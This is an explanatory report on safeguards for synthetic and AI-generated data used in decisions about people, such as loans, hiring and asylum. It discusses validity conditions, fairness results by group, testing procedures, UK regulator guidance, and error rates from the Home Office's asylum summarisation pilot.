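# Safeguards for AI-generated data used in decisions about people

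## What is AI-generated data, and how does it reach decisions about people?

AI-generated data is information that an AI system produces, rather than information someone collects by asking, measuring or observing. It now influences decisions about who gets a loan, a job interview, urgent treatment or asylum. A *consequential decision* is one that has a legal or similarly serious effect on a person. The term covers refusing someone a mortgage or a disability benefit, but normally not choosing the order of films on their streaming page.

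AI-generated data reaches decisions about people in two ways. An organisation may build or test a scoring system on *synthetic data*, artificial records that an algorithm makes to replace or supplement records collected from real people. An AI system may also produce something about a particular person, such as a summary of her interview, which then goes into her file. The safeguards that might catch or limit errors are testing, disclosure of origin (telling the people who use the data, or those it affects, that AI generated it), human review, a way for the affected person to correct and challenge the result, and rules that vary with the use.

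### Synthetic data

Frayling, Bharat and colleagues surveyed 44 journal articles and 112 public-facing items in *A review of synthetic data terminology for privacy preserving use cases* and found no universally accepted definition of synthetic data. Many authors took the meaning for granted or described only the kind they were working with. The practice predates the current wave of AI, as researchers were running simulations that produced artificial data in the 1940s. In 1993, the statistician Donald Rubin proposed releasing synthetic records in place of confidential ones so that more people could study them. That same year, Roderick Little pointed to limits in the quality of fully synthetic data and suggested replacing only some of the values. The US Federal Reserve Board took a similar approach in 1997, replacing the most revealing sums of money in a household finance survey with synthetic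 figures.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, makes the same distinction. Its *Synthetic data* page calls data "partially" synthetic when an algorithm replaces some variables and "fully" synthetic when it replaces all of them. For example, a hospital's emergency admissions data would be partially synthetic if the locations and arrival times were invented but the reasons for admission were real.

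Fraudulent payments are typically fewer than 0.2% of all card transactions, so a bank may have too few examples to train a fraud detector. The Synthetic Data Expert Group, convened by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK lenders, describes one way to generate artificial examples in *Using Synthetic Data in Financial Services* (2024). An algorithm picks a field at random, such as the amount, and draws a value, say £2,000, according to how often each amount occurs in real frauds. It then picks another field, such as the type of shop, and draws a value, say electronics retailer, from the shops that go with frauds of £2,000. It repeats this until the record is complete, and the bank discards any record that reproduces a real customer's transaction.

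The synthetic data in that procedure is derived entirely from the real frauds, so it inherits any flaws in the data about them. The ICO warns that if the original dataset does not represent the population of interest, the synthetic version will not either. It also says that an organisation using synthetic data for decisions with legal or health consequences must assess and mitigate any bias. The ICO's definition covers only data modelled on real data, but some synthetic data is made without it.

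### The assumptions behind the data

In *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, the legal scholars Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2025) offer a wider classification of synthetic data, based on what its makers assume about the "ground truth" (the real state of affairs the data purports to represent). They illustrate each type with a well-known failure.

In 2014 Amazon began building software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reports that the company trained its models on résumés it had received over ten years, most of them from men. The software marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. It gave higher ratings to résumés with verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male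 engineers' résumés. Amazon edited out these terms but could not be sure that the models would not discriminate in other ways, and it had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Dastin's sources said that recruiters had looked at the rankings but had not relied solely on them, while Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

Amazon's training data was real. What Cofone and colleagues ask is whether synthetic data could have helped, and the answer differs by type.

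*Transformed data* is collected data altered to hide details while preserving chosen statistical properties, for instance by shifting patients' ages slightly up or down. Amazon could have disguised the gendered parts of its résumés and sent them to outsiders to find out what had gone wrong. That might have protected the applicants' privacy, but it could not have made the résumés more representative, because transformed data keeps every gap in the original and adds some distortion.

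*Augmented data* adds artificial records to collected ones to bring the dataset closer to the ground truth. In Amazon's case, the company would have generated extra résumés for women. It would have had to make assumptions about how much past hiring had unfairly excluded women, and whether the women who deserved an interview now would resemble the women or the men it had hired before.

*Simulated data* is generated from background knowledge, without directly using collected records. For example, Amazon could have decided that its past female hires were a poor guide and invented résumés of successful women. But it would then have needed a theory of what makes an employee succeed, including whether the signs of success differ between men and women and whether the same qualities would matter in a more balanced workforce.

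A buyer or regulator can learn little about data from the label "synthetic". Simulated games of Go can be perfectly reliable without any collected data because the rules of Go are known exactly, but nobody has exact rules for what makes an engineer promising. Data built directly on collected records can also mislead. Cofone and colleagues give the example of three data points, where much depends on whether one assumes that they lie on a line, a parabola or a triangle. Generating a thousand more points along the wrong curve makes the dataset look complete but leaves it wrong. They add that this can be worse than a visible gap, because users can at least see from noisy results that the data is thin.

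Their article comments on earlier work by Michal Gal and Orla Lynskey, who classify synthetic data by how much collected data goes into it and favour rules on how people use it. Cofone and colleagues accept much of this, but also want the makers of synthetic data to disclose their assumptions. They think the law should neither disfavour all such data nor exempt it from scrutiny.

The argument is persuasive but limited, because it rests on worked examples rather than measurement. It also requires somebody to be able to state the assumptions, which is realistic for a simulation written by hand but much less so for a large generative model, where the assumptions are embedded in a system that the data's makers did not design. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 29 AI practitioners and responsible-AI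 experts from 14 organisations in the United States. The practitioners struggled to understand and control what their generating models produced, and found it hard to depict under-represented groups accurately. Most of their checking was "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". They worked mainly on language systems, so lenders and hospitals may do better, but many developers could not readily meet a duty to disclose assumptions.

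Dastin reports that faults in the underlying data also led Amazon's software to recommend unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random. A better balance of men and women in the data would probably not have fixed this.

### Generated records

A *generated record* is a summary, transcript, score or inferred value that an AI system produces about one identifiable person. It contains claims that can be true or false of that person. If a summary gives March as the month a claimant left her country, and she left in May, the summary is wrong. A synthetic résumé describes no real person, so it cannot be wrong about anyone in particular, although it may be unrealistic, and a thousand of them may misrepresent women as a group.

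*Source material* is the original interview, recording or document from which the system made the record, and it is the evidence that would settle a question about the record. For example, a recording of a consultation is source material, and the clinical note that an AI tool drafts from it is a generated record.

Scores and inferences are harder to prove wrong. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of an insurer whose system analyses the words and sentiment in drivers' social media posts, classes each driver as "safe" or "unsafe", and converts the class into a risk score that sets the premium. A careful driver classed as unsafe could object that the label is wrong. But if the system had put her chance of a crash at 8%, she could not prove that number false, even by going a year without an accident. She could only check the posts the system used and dispute whether posts help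 predict how someone drives.

### From synthetic applicants to a loan

Two kinds of organisation handle the data along the way. The *developer* builds the AI system and the *deployer* uses it in its own decisions. A software company that sells a credit-scoring model is a developer, and the bank that runs its customers through the model is a deployer; a bank that builds its own model is both. (EU law calls the developer the "provider".)

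Suppose a lender wants to build a new credit score from its past loans. It has no repayment history for the applicants it rejected, and it did not reject them at random. A model trained only on the accepted applicants is likely to underestimate the risk of people who resemble the rejected ones.

Lenders have long filled in the missing repayment outcomes of rejected applicants with a technique called reject inference. They estimate whether each applicant would have repaid if accepted, then add the estimate to the training data as though it had happened, so the record combines a real application with a synthetic outcome. The FCA's Synthetic Data Expert Group describes a refinement in which a separate model estimates how likely each person was to be accepted. The lender then raises the predicted risk most for those with the lowest chance, because they differ most from the customers whose behaviour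 it knows.

The first serious error can enter at this step. If the lender sets the invented risk too high, the model will reject people who would have repaid, and if it sets the risk too low, the model will approve people who cannot afford the debt. When a lender has rejected 80% of past applicants, the invented outcomes influence the model more than the real ones do. The lender cannot check them against what really happened, because the loans were never made. It can get an approximate check by hiding the real outcomes of some accepted applicants and seeing how well its method recovers them, or by asking credit reference agencies how rejected applicants fared with other lenders. The group prefers outside data where a lender can get it, because "one cannot create information from nothing".

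The lender may also add wholly synthetic applicants, perhaps because past approvals were biased and it wants the training data to reflect a broader public. *Generating and Using Synthetic Data for Models in Financial Services* (2025), from the FCA's Synthetic Data Expert Group, warns that this can distort the relationships between indicators of creditworthiness, damaging both accuracy and the fairness it was meant to improve. If synthetic records dominate, the model may also learn artefacts of the algorithm that generated them. Testing the model on more synthetic data may then miss the fault. This is one reason why researchers such as Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, have examined when synthetic data is suitable.

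When a real person applies, the lender enters her actual income and credit history, and the model returns a score, which is itself a generated record. She might notice that the lender has her income wrong, but she can't tell that invented applicants influenced how much weight the model gives to it, because nothing in her file shows this. The developer's data scientists could tell if they kept a note of how they made the invented records, and so could the lender's own checkers if the developer passed the note on. The lender can learn from defaults that it approves too freely, but it can't learn from repayments that it wrongly refused people, because they never got a loan to repay.

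### From an interview to an official's decision

In the other, shorter route, an official interviews a person, an AI tool summarises the transcript, and an official reads the summary before deciding. The UK Home Office uses a tool of this kind for asylum claims, where transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, according to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

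The transcript may already contain an error made by the interpreter or the typist. The tool may then alter a fact or leave one out. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* summarises a legal opinion on the asylum tools in which three barristers stressed this step. They said the tools "create new text", whereas an index would only organise existing text. Omissions are the hardest errors to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong.

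The official could find it by going back to the source material. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Alex Norris (2026) stated that officials must read all the evidence before they decide a claim. But the summaries in the Home Office pilot gave no references to the transcript, and some officials said they saved little time as a result. Checking the summaries properly reduces the time savings that justified the tool.

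The claimant could find the error far more easily because she knows what she said, but she does not see the summary. In October 2026, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the digital rights charity Open Rights Group, found that the Home Office still did not tell claimants that AI was summarising their cases, and that its own experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July.

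### Automated decision-making

An official who reads a summary and then decides is at least nominally in charge. *Automated decision-making* (ADM) means making a consequential decision without meaningful human involvement. Under UK law, human involvement is meaningful only if a person with authority, competence and the relevant facts really influences the decision. The ICO gives the example of a hospital where a system sorts incoming patients by urgency, using their symptoms, history and demographic details. If the hospital treats patients in that order with no meaningful human involvement, it is engaged in ADM. Using AI to summarise a meeting usually falls outside the rules, because in most cases the summary has no serious effect on anyone.

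That guidance is a draft, written after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the law, and the ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May. It advises organisations to consider together whether there is a decision, whether its effect is significant and whether a person was meaningfully involved, because an organisation that misidentifies the decision will probably look for human involvement at the wrong stage. For example, a bank might employ someone to approve every refusal letter, but if a score had already determined who would be refused, that approval would not take the refusals outside the rules on automated decision-making.

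## Can a model built on synthetic data be trusted to judge real people?

The *target population* is the real people an organisation will use a system to make decisions about. For a lender, that means everyone who will apply for the loan, including the kind of applicant it used to reject. A model trained on synthetic data may judge these people well, but nobody can establish that from the synthetic data alone, however realistic it looks. Establishing it requires running the model on real members of the target population and counting its mistakes for each group.

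Kulynych and colleagues work out what synthetic data would have to achieve in each of its main uses, and when it can't achieve this. The two uses that matter most for decisions about people are releasing synthetic records in place of real ones that an organisation can't share, and adding synthetic records to real ones in the hope of training a better model.

### Replacing real records

Suppose a hospital wants an outside company to build a model that predicts which patients will be readmitted, but it cannot share their records. It trains a generator on the records and gives the company the generator's output. Call the real dataset S, the synthetic one S̃, and the analysis that the company wants to run f. The analysis could be anything from taking an average to training a model. The synthetic data is a valid substitute if

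f(S) ≈ f(S̃), for every analysis f that the company intends to run.

The condition requires that the company get nearly the same answer from the synthetic data as it would have got from the real data. Because the generator works partly at random, "nearly the same" means close with high probability. The condition applies to a particular set of analyses, so it makes little sense to call a dataset valid without saying which analyses it is valid for. For example, synthetic patients could have the right average age but the wrong relationship between age and readmission.

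The hospital could check by running the company's analyses on both datasets. But Kulynych and colleagues point out that if it knows the analyses and can run them on the real data, it could simply send the company the results. Data holders tend to check something simpler, such as whether each pair of variables is related in the same way in both datasets. For a few basic models, there are proofs that a good match on such checks limits how wrong the final analysis can be, but such proofs are hard to obtain for more complex models.

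The hospital cannot make a synthetic dataset that is valid for every analysis without exposing its patients. Suppose the data gave the exact number of patients with diabetes, and also the exact number excluding the only 93-year-old. Anyone could subtract one from the other and learn whether she has diabetes. Small inaccuracies do not remove the problem. In 2003 the computer scientists Dinur and Nissim showed that an attacker who gets approximately correct answers to enough simple questions can reconstruct nearly everyone's record, and the number of questions needed can be just a fixed multiple of the number of people. Inventing every row in the synthetic dataset does not prevent this, because the attacker works from the totals.

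The hospital therefore has to choose which analyses to protect. The US Census Bureau did so for the 2020 census, after researchers showed they could reconstruct individual responses from the published 2010 figures. It built its synthetic records to be accurate for important uses, such as the population counts for redrawing electoral districts. Critics still objected, partly because the errors fell unevenly. Kulynych and colleagues recommend giving researchers controlled access to the real data instead when nobody can list the analyses in advance, as with plans to open European health records to many kinds of research.

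In a trial reported by the FCA's Synthetic Data Expert Group, a model that classifies bank transactions became less accurate as synthetic data replaced real data in its training set. When half the training data was synthetic, accuracy was 2.5% lower than with real data only. The shortfall was 5% when 70% of the data was synthetic and 32% when all of it was. The group concluded that this project needed at least 30% real data. That figure comes from preliminary work on one task, so a lender would be unwise to apply it to a credit-scoring model.

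### Adding to real records

A developer that adds synthetic records to its own data does not need the two to match. It needs the additions to make the model better at its job, and Kulynych and colleagues write that condition as

L_Q(θ_aug) < L_Q(θ_base).

θ (theta) stands for a trained model, specifically the numbers it has learned. The developer gets θ_base by training on its real "base" data alone, and θ_aug by training on the same data augmented with synthetic records. L_Q measures how badly a model does on the target population Q, for instance the share of people it misjudges. So the condition holds if the model trained with the synthetic records makes fewer mistakes about that population than the model trained without them.

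The condition does not require the synthetic records to look real. Better performance on people like those already in the developer's files does not count towards meeting it unless those people resemble the target population.

Suppose a lender's past borrowers include 9,800 employees and 200 self-employed people, and nearly all of the self-employed are accountants or dentists. The lender now expects applications from delivery drivers and market traders. It trains a generator on its 200 self-employed borrowers and produces another 4,800, so that the self-employed make up a third of its training data. The table looks far more balanced, but the generator was trained almost entirely on accountants and dentists, whose records don't show how a driver's irregular income relates to repayment. Any records it produces for drivers therefore depend on its built-in assumptions, which is why Cofone and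 colleagues judge augmented data by the assumptions behind it.

Data that a developer generates from its own records can still help a little by stopping a model from fixing on quirks of the few examples it has, an effect known as regularisation. Kulynych and colleagues cite studies that found at most modest gains over methods that need far fewer resources, such as duplicating records from the smaller group or interpolating between them. They think claims of "more representative" data from this technique probably overstate what it can do when the original data leaves people out.

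An outside source can supply the missing information, such as another institution's records, expert knowledge or a generator already trained on a wider population. The lender, for example, could use a credit reference agency's data on how drivers repaid other loans. The source has to contain information about the target population that the lender's own files lack, which a large or external dataset does not necessarily have.

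### A favourable case from medical imaging

The best-known evidence for augmentation is now more than two years old. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing random noise, on medical images. They used it to generate images with a given diagnosis, and sometimes a given sex or hospital, then trained a diagnostic model on a mixture of real and synthetic images. They tested the diagnostic model on real images, including some from places that had supplied none of its labelled training data.

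The most striking result was for skin disease. The researchers used labelled training images from the United States and deliberately limited one sex to at most 100 of them. On American test images, the model trained with added synthetic images was 27.3% better than the baseline at detecting three high-risk skin cancers. On 6,639 Australian images it was 63.5% better, and the gap between the sexes was 7.5 times smaller. Both percentages are relative changes, not percentage points. The sex that was scarce in training was over-represented in the Australian images, so improvements for that group counted for more there.

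This case fits the theory well because the skin-image generator had trained on unlabelled images from Australia and Colombia, which gave it information about those populations that the baseline's labelled data lacked.

The chest X-ray results fit less well. The generator and the diagnostic model were both trained on one collection of 201,055 X-rays, and neither was trained on images from the second collection, which the researchers used as an outside test. Yet on that test the average score across five conditions rose by 5.2%, and the gap between men and women fell by 44.6%. Ktena and colleagues describe diffusion models as a form of regularisation, which may explain the gains, since the extra variety could have kept the diagnostic model from relying on accidental features of the first collection. So self-generated data may help in a new setting, but a developer should not assume that it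 will, because no one could have predicted these gains from the first collection alone.

In a third experiment, on detecting breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, the researchers trained a model using both synthetic images and random colour changes. Its accuracy at a new hospital was 48.5% higher than the baseline's but only 3.2% higher than that of a model trained with the colour changes alone, so most of the improvement could be had without synthetic images.

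All these tests used stored images, and X-rays differ greatly from loan applications, so the results may not carry over. Ktena and colleagues advised against substituting generated images for further data collection, and wanted rigorous evaluation on real images, ideally from outside the original source.

### Why the proof needs real people

Ktena and colleagues could show that their method worked because they had thousands of real, labelled images from the new setting. Developers often turn to synthetic data because they lack real data like this. Kulynych and colleagues call this a circular dependency, because the shortage of real data about a group that leads developers to generate synthetic data also prevents anyone from finding out whether the synthetic data helped.

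An organization with too little real data to train a model may still have enough to test one. Training may take thousands of examples, while a few hundred may be enough for testing. A lender that cannot find 5,000 self-employed drivers with known repayment histories might find 400, and could use their records to test a model trained on synthetic data.

How many it needs depends on how precise an answer it wants. If a model misjudges a proportion p of a random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error is roughly

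1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If the model gets 10 out of 100 drivers wrong, its error rate is 10%. The square root is 0.03 and the margin is about 6 percentage points, so the true rate for drivers could plausibly be from 4% to 16%. With 400 drivers and the same error rate, the margin is about 3 points, giving a range of 7% to 13%. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, and a margin of 1 point would take nearly 3,500 drivers.

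Comparing two groups is even harder. If the lender also tests 900 employees and finds the same 10% error rate, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is a little over 6 percentage points. The test could therefore miss a noticeably higher error rate for drivers.

Adding synthetic drivers to the test set does not reduce the lender's uncertainty about real drivers. If the lender adds 9,900 synthetic drivers to its 100 real ones, and the model gets 4% of the synthetic drivers wrong because they are tidier than real people, the combined error rate is 4.1%, with an apparent margin of 0.4 points. That looks far more precise than the 10%, give or take 6 points, measured on the real drivers alone, but it describes a population that is 99% invented. The lender could find out whether its synthetic drivers were too easy only by testing the model on more real ones.

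Kulynych and colleagues describe this fault in statistics generally. Ordinary formulas for confidence intervals assume every observation is a genuine draw from the population, so they ignore the error the generator introduces. Some specialised methods, such as *prediction-powered inference*, do account for it. In this method, a researcher has a small set of people with known outcomes and a large set of real people without them. A model predicts the missing outcomes, and the known cases show how far off the predictions tend to be, so the researcher can correct for the error. If the predictions are good, this can legitimately narrow the confidence interval. But the method works only for certain quantities, such as averages, and it needs real people in both sets. Research on similar guarantees for wholly synthetic records has only recently begun.

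### Measured effects on smaller groups

An error that is small on average may be concentrated in one group. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, using nearly 490,000 US census survey records of white and Black people from five states. White people outnumbered Black people by about ten to one. The researchers generated synthetic versions of the data, trained models on them to predict whether a person's income was high or low, and tested the models on real people.

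A generator may serve one group worse than another for two reasons. It has fewer records from a smaller group, so chance has more influence on its estimates of that group's characteristics. It may also be too simple for the group. If income depends on a combination of three factors for one group and two for another, a generator that can link only two factors at a time will misrepresent the first group even when the groups are the same size. In experiments with artificial populations, the two problems added to each other.

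Privacy protection can make synthetic data less accurate, especially for small groups. The usual technique is *differential privacy*, which adds random noise so that the output reveals little about whether any one person was in the data. Changing one person's record can alter the probability of any given output by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.05 when the parameter ε (epsilon) is 0.05, 2.7 when it is 1 and 22,000 when it is 10. Smaller values of ε give stronger privacy but add more noise. Noise that shifts a count by 10 is a 0.2% error if the true count is 5,000, but a 20% error if the true count is 50.

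The table below gives results from Andrey and colleagues for two generators. AIM can represent fairly complex relationships between variables, while MST keeps only a sparse set of links. Each figure is the drop in a model's score for ranking people by income when it was trained on synthetic rather than real data. The score is the area under the ROC curve, on a 100-point scale where random guessing scores 50.

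| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, no noise | 0.74 | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.48 |
| AIM, strong noise (ε = 1) | 1.20 | 1.56 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| AIM, separate generator for each group, strong noise | 1.36 | 1.56 | 2.55 | 2.71 |
| MST, no noise | 7.94 | 10.36 | 8.02 | 9.93 |
| MST, separate generator for each group, no noise | 7.29 | 12.69 | 16.17 | 11.43 |

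With AIM, Black men and women lost more than white men and women, though the losses were small for everyone. Under strong noise, Black men lost a further 0.70 points, white men 0.46 and Black women only 0.43, so group size does not fully explain the differences. The choice of generator mattered much more than the noise. With MST, the losses were around 8 to 10 points, and women fared worse than men.

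The last row shows that choosing synthetic data solely by its resemblance to the original can lead a developer to pick the worse dataset. Andrey and colleagues tried training a separate generator for each group. For Black men, this cut the average distance between MST's synthetic data and the real data, measured over pairs of variables, by more than half, but the models trained on that synthetic data became twice as bad for them.

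Even the smaller racial group in this study had roughly 45,000 people. Many lenders and hospitals would have only a few hundred records for the groups they are worried about, and the effects could well be larger with so little data.

*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) tested eight standard fairness corrections on models trained with privacy-protected synthetic data. The study used four datasets, including income records and the criminal histories of 5,050 defendants, and varied ε from 0.05 to 20. It repeated each experiment 20 times and measured the final results on real records not used to train the generator. Synthetic data with privacy noise could reduce both accuracy and fairness, and the corrections recovered part of the fairness.

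Correcting the model's decisions after it had made them generally gave the best balance between fairness and accuracy. One such correction reverses some decisions about people close to the cut-off, where the model's predictions are least certain. Another changes some decisions at random, with probabilities chosen to even out the error rates between groups. Reweighting the training records was also dependable, but it usually reduced accuracy somewhat. The most drastic method, which rewrites the data to hide group membership, brought the groups' results closest together but made the predictions much worse. On the defendants' data, it sometimes failed completely, leaving only one outcome for the model to learn.

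The successful corrections still need real data. In the main experiments, Angelozzi and Arcolezi set aside a fifth of the real records to tune the corrections, and the privacy guarantee did not cover those records. Both corrections to finished decisions also require knowing a person's group, which a lender may not record.

### How to test such a model

These results suggest a procedure. Before generating any data, the developer first sets aside real cases that won't be used to build either the generator or the model. If the developer waits until later, the synthetic data may already contain traces of the test cases, and the model will score well because it has partly memorized them. The FCA's Synthetic Data Expert Group advises developers to investigate any improvement they can't explain, since such leaks can inflate the results.

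The cases set aside should come from the target population, with enough people from small groups to give a useful margin of error. This is hard for a lender, which doesn't know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. It could approve a small random sample of people it would normally refuse and see who repays. This would give it real outcomes, though some of the loans would go bad and it would have to avoid lending to people who plainly couldn't afford it.

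Next, the developer trains a second model on the real data alone and tests both on the same held-back people. Ideally, it should also train a third using a simple alternative to synthetic data, such as duplicated records, because the generator added little beyond the effect of colour changes in the lymph node experiment. In its first report, the FCA's Synthetic Data Expert Group warned that better results on the mixture of real and synthetic training data are "self-fulfilling". It wanted to see improvement on unseen cases, ideally all real, even if there were few.

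Small samples also justify only cautious conclusions. Suppose that among 100 drivers the augmented model corrects seven of the baseline's mistakes and makes three new ones, a net improvement of four cases. If the two models were equally good and disagreed in this way about ten drivers, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in three.

The developer then reports each kind of error separately for each group, because refusing a driver who would have repaid a loan does a different harm from approving one who can't afford it. Angelozzi and Arcolezi measure the difference between groups in overall accuracy, in the share of deserving people the model approves, and in the share of all people it approves. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, if 80% of deserving applicants in each group get a loan, but one group contains more deserving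 applicants, the overall approval rates will still differ.

Rare cases need separate attention because an average can hide errors on them. If a triage model makes no mistakes on 30 patients with an unusual condition, its true error rate for such patients could still be nearly 10%. Developers can use synthetic cases to look for faults, for example by inventing a patient with an odd combination of symptoms and checking whether the model handles it correctly. A failure is worth investigating even if no such patient has come in yet. However, even a thousand successes on invented patients would not show how often the model fails with real ones.

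Checking which variables the model relies on also helps. Members of the FCA's expert group have seen models trained on synthetic data put disproportionate weight on a few variables, which can mean the data is simpler than the reality it is meant to represent.

After launch, the deployer should keep comparing predictions with outcomes, again by group, because people's circumstances change after the synthetic data is made. The deployer can't observe these outcomes for anyone the system refuses, so the lender would need to keep approving its random sample for as long as it used the model.

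### What regulators ask for

UK guidance supports much of this procedure. The ICO requires a bias assessment for decisions with legal or health consequences. It also says that organisations should be able to detect and correct bias during generation, ensure that the data is representative, and keep monitoring it. It does not specify how many real cases to test or how large a difference between groups is too large.

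The ICO's privacy advice can conflict with its advice on bias. To stop outsiders from identifying people, it suggests removing outliers or using differential privacy. But the outliers may be people a model already judges poorly, and the noise that differential privacy adds can distort the data on small groups. The ICO acknowledges that these measures make the data less useful and that an acceptable balance is sometimes impossible, for example in fraud detection, which depends on outliers. An organisation that follows the privacy advice should therefore repeat its tests by group afterwards.

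In finance, the most detailed advice comes from the second report by the FCA's Synthetic Data Expert Group, published in August 2025. It recommends training on synthetic data and testing on real data, with a model trained on real data as the benchmark, and warns that the real test data may also be biased or incomplete. It treats bias checking as a continuing cycle in which the developer goes back to the generator after a poor result on real cases. But the report carries a disclaimer that it is not guidance and does not represent the FCA's views. Lenders must instead follow the general law, including the Equality Act 2010 and the FCA's Consumer Duty, which the group names as especially relevant to credit scoring.

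The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and the PHG Foundation, a health policy organisation, jointly set out considerations for medical devices in *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (2025). It deals mainly with tables of patient data that manufacturers use, before a product reaches the market, to train, tune and test models that predict a patient's risk or support clinical decisions. It supplements the existing rules on devices. The PHG Foundation says synthetic data raises particular issues when it makes up a substantial part of the evidence in an application for approval.

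## How often do AI-written summaries and notes misstate a person's case?

Specialists rejected 9% of the AI-written summaries of asylum interviews in a 2024 UK pilot. In a sample from live use in 2026, 22% failed a first check and 15% failed a second. These rates depend on who checked the summaries and what standard they used. Researchers have also found errors in other AI-generated records, but their methods don't yield a comparable rate.

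### What can go wrong in a summary

Suppose an asylum claimant tells her interviewer that police held her for two days in March, that her brother belonged to a banned party, and that she fled in May after a second threat. A summary might add that the police beat her, which she never said. AI researchers call this a hallucination. The summary might also wrongly attribute her brother's party membership to her, or omit the second threat. It might get every fact right but change the emphasis, for example by describing her two days in custody as "difficulties with the police". The wording may also differ by group, if the tool tends to write "detained" for men and "difficulties" for women who gave the same account.

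An official who doubts the beating can search the transcript for it and find nothing. The wrong attribution is harder to catch, because a search for the party's name finds a match and she has to read the passage around it. She can't search for an omission, because she doesn't know what is missing. If the summary makes 20 statements, she can check them with 20 look-ups, but to be sure it left out nothing important she must read all 50 pages of the transcript.

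Omissions are also harder to define. A one-page summary of a 50-page transcript leaves out most of it on purpose. Leaving out the second threat is an error only because the decision depends on what would happen to the claimant if she went back. Competent officials may disagree about whether a detail matters, so any count of omissions depends on who marks the summary and what they think it is for.

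A difference in wording between groups, such as men and women, shows up only when someone compares many summaries from each. In a single record, "difficulties with the police" could pass as a fair description of one woman's account.

### The asylum pilot

The Home Office piloted its summarisation tool in two eight-week phases in 2024, in two decision-making units that happened to be available. In May and June, 60 officials used the tool and 15 worked without it. In September and October, 45 used it and 15 did not. Across both phases, officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Those with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. These times came from the officials' own logs.

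Technical specialists checked each summary for accuracy before any official saw it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. If there were roughly as many summaries as logged cases, the specialists removed about 30. The Home Office evaluation gives only the overall 9% figure and does not separate inventions from omissions or minor errors from serious ones.

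The department then reviewed a sample of decisions from each group using Calibre, its system for recording quality checks. A similar proportion of decisions passed in both groups, and reviewers attributed none of the failures to the tool. The evaluation concluded that the tool had made decisions neither better nor worse. But the specialists had already removed the 9% of summaries they knew to be faulty, so the pilot could not show what happens when an official relies on one of those.

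The pilot was also too small to rule out real harm. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, gives a baseline. Tuckett is the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, and his figures show that about 7% of the asylum decisions sampled in the year to March 2025 received the lowest quality score. That score covers decisions that were probably wrong and those with critical errors on matters such as safeguarding. Suppose reviewers had scored all 429 cases in the pilot and 7% of each group had failed in this way. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would be

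1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × (1/334 + 1/95)) ≈ 0.058,

or nearly 6 percentage points. The tool could have raised the rate of such decisions from 7% to 12% without the comparison reliably detecting it. In fact the reviewers looked at only a sample of the cases, so the real margin was wider.

Calibre scores are unreliable. For the year to October 2025, Tuckett's inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office's analysis gave 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two figures. Senior caseworkers also recheck the work of technical specialists, the same kind of staff who screened the pilot's summaries. In the year that included the pilot, only 28% of these rechecks on decisions gave a satisfactory score. The specialists may well have been more careful with the summaries, but the 9% figure depends on their judgement and could be too high or too low.

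People often quote another figure from the pilot, that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. It comes from a survey that 26 of the 60 officials in the first phase answered, so it represents about six people. Even if those 26 were a random sample of a much larger workforce, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 42%. Only six people replied after the second phase, and the Home Office left their answers out. The figure also measures users' confidence in summaries that had already passed the specialists' check, not how often the summaries were wrong. Yet when an MP asked about error rates in April 2026, Norris gave the 23% alongside the 9%.

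Only 42% of the respondents, about 11 people, thought the summary gave them the right amount of information. The designers had left out transcript references to keep the pilot technically simple, and according to the evaluation, they could revisit this choice. References would make it much quicker to check for invented facts and wrong attributions, but they would help little with omissions, because a fact missing from the summary has no reference.

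The pilot gives reasonable evidence that officials found the tool usable and thought it saved time, and a rough idea of how often specialists would reject its output. It provides little evidence about bias. The evaluation found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but by its own account had too few cases to test every characteristic. It recommended fixing the tool's known limitations before a full rollout and monitoring it continuously in the early stages.

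### After the rollout

The tool went live on 27 April 2026. The next day, Norris told Parliament that arrangements for its continuing evaluation were still "being set out". When asked how the department would keep faulty summaries from caseworkers, he cited the rule that officials must read all the evidence, and regular quality checks on whether they have considered every document.

Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, objected that caseworkers do not have to check the summary against the transcript. Alsherif works for Open Rights Group, which had commissioned the legal opinion on the tools. The objection is compatible with the minister's statement, because an official can read every page of a transcript and still base the decision on the summary's version of events if she never compares the two. Experiments on reviewers are needed to measure how well people catch such errors,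 but the rule as the minister described it does not require officials to check for them.

The time saving is also hard to reconcile with officials reading the whole transcript. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that the 23 minutes saved were time spent reviewing the transcript, and argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces that review. That may be a little too strong, because officials in the pilot said the summary refreshed their memory of a case, and a reader who knows the outline can read a document faster. But nobody has measured how much of the saving comes from faster reading and how much from skipping.

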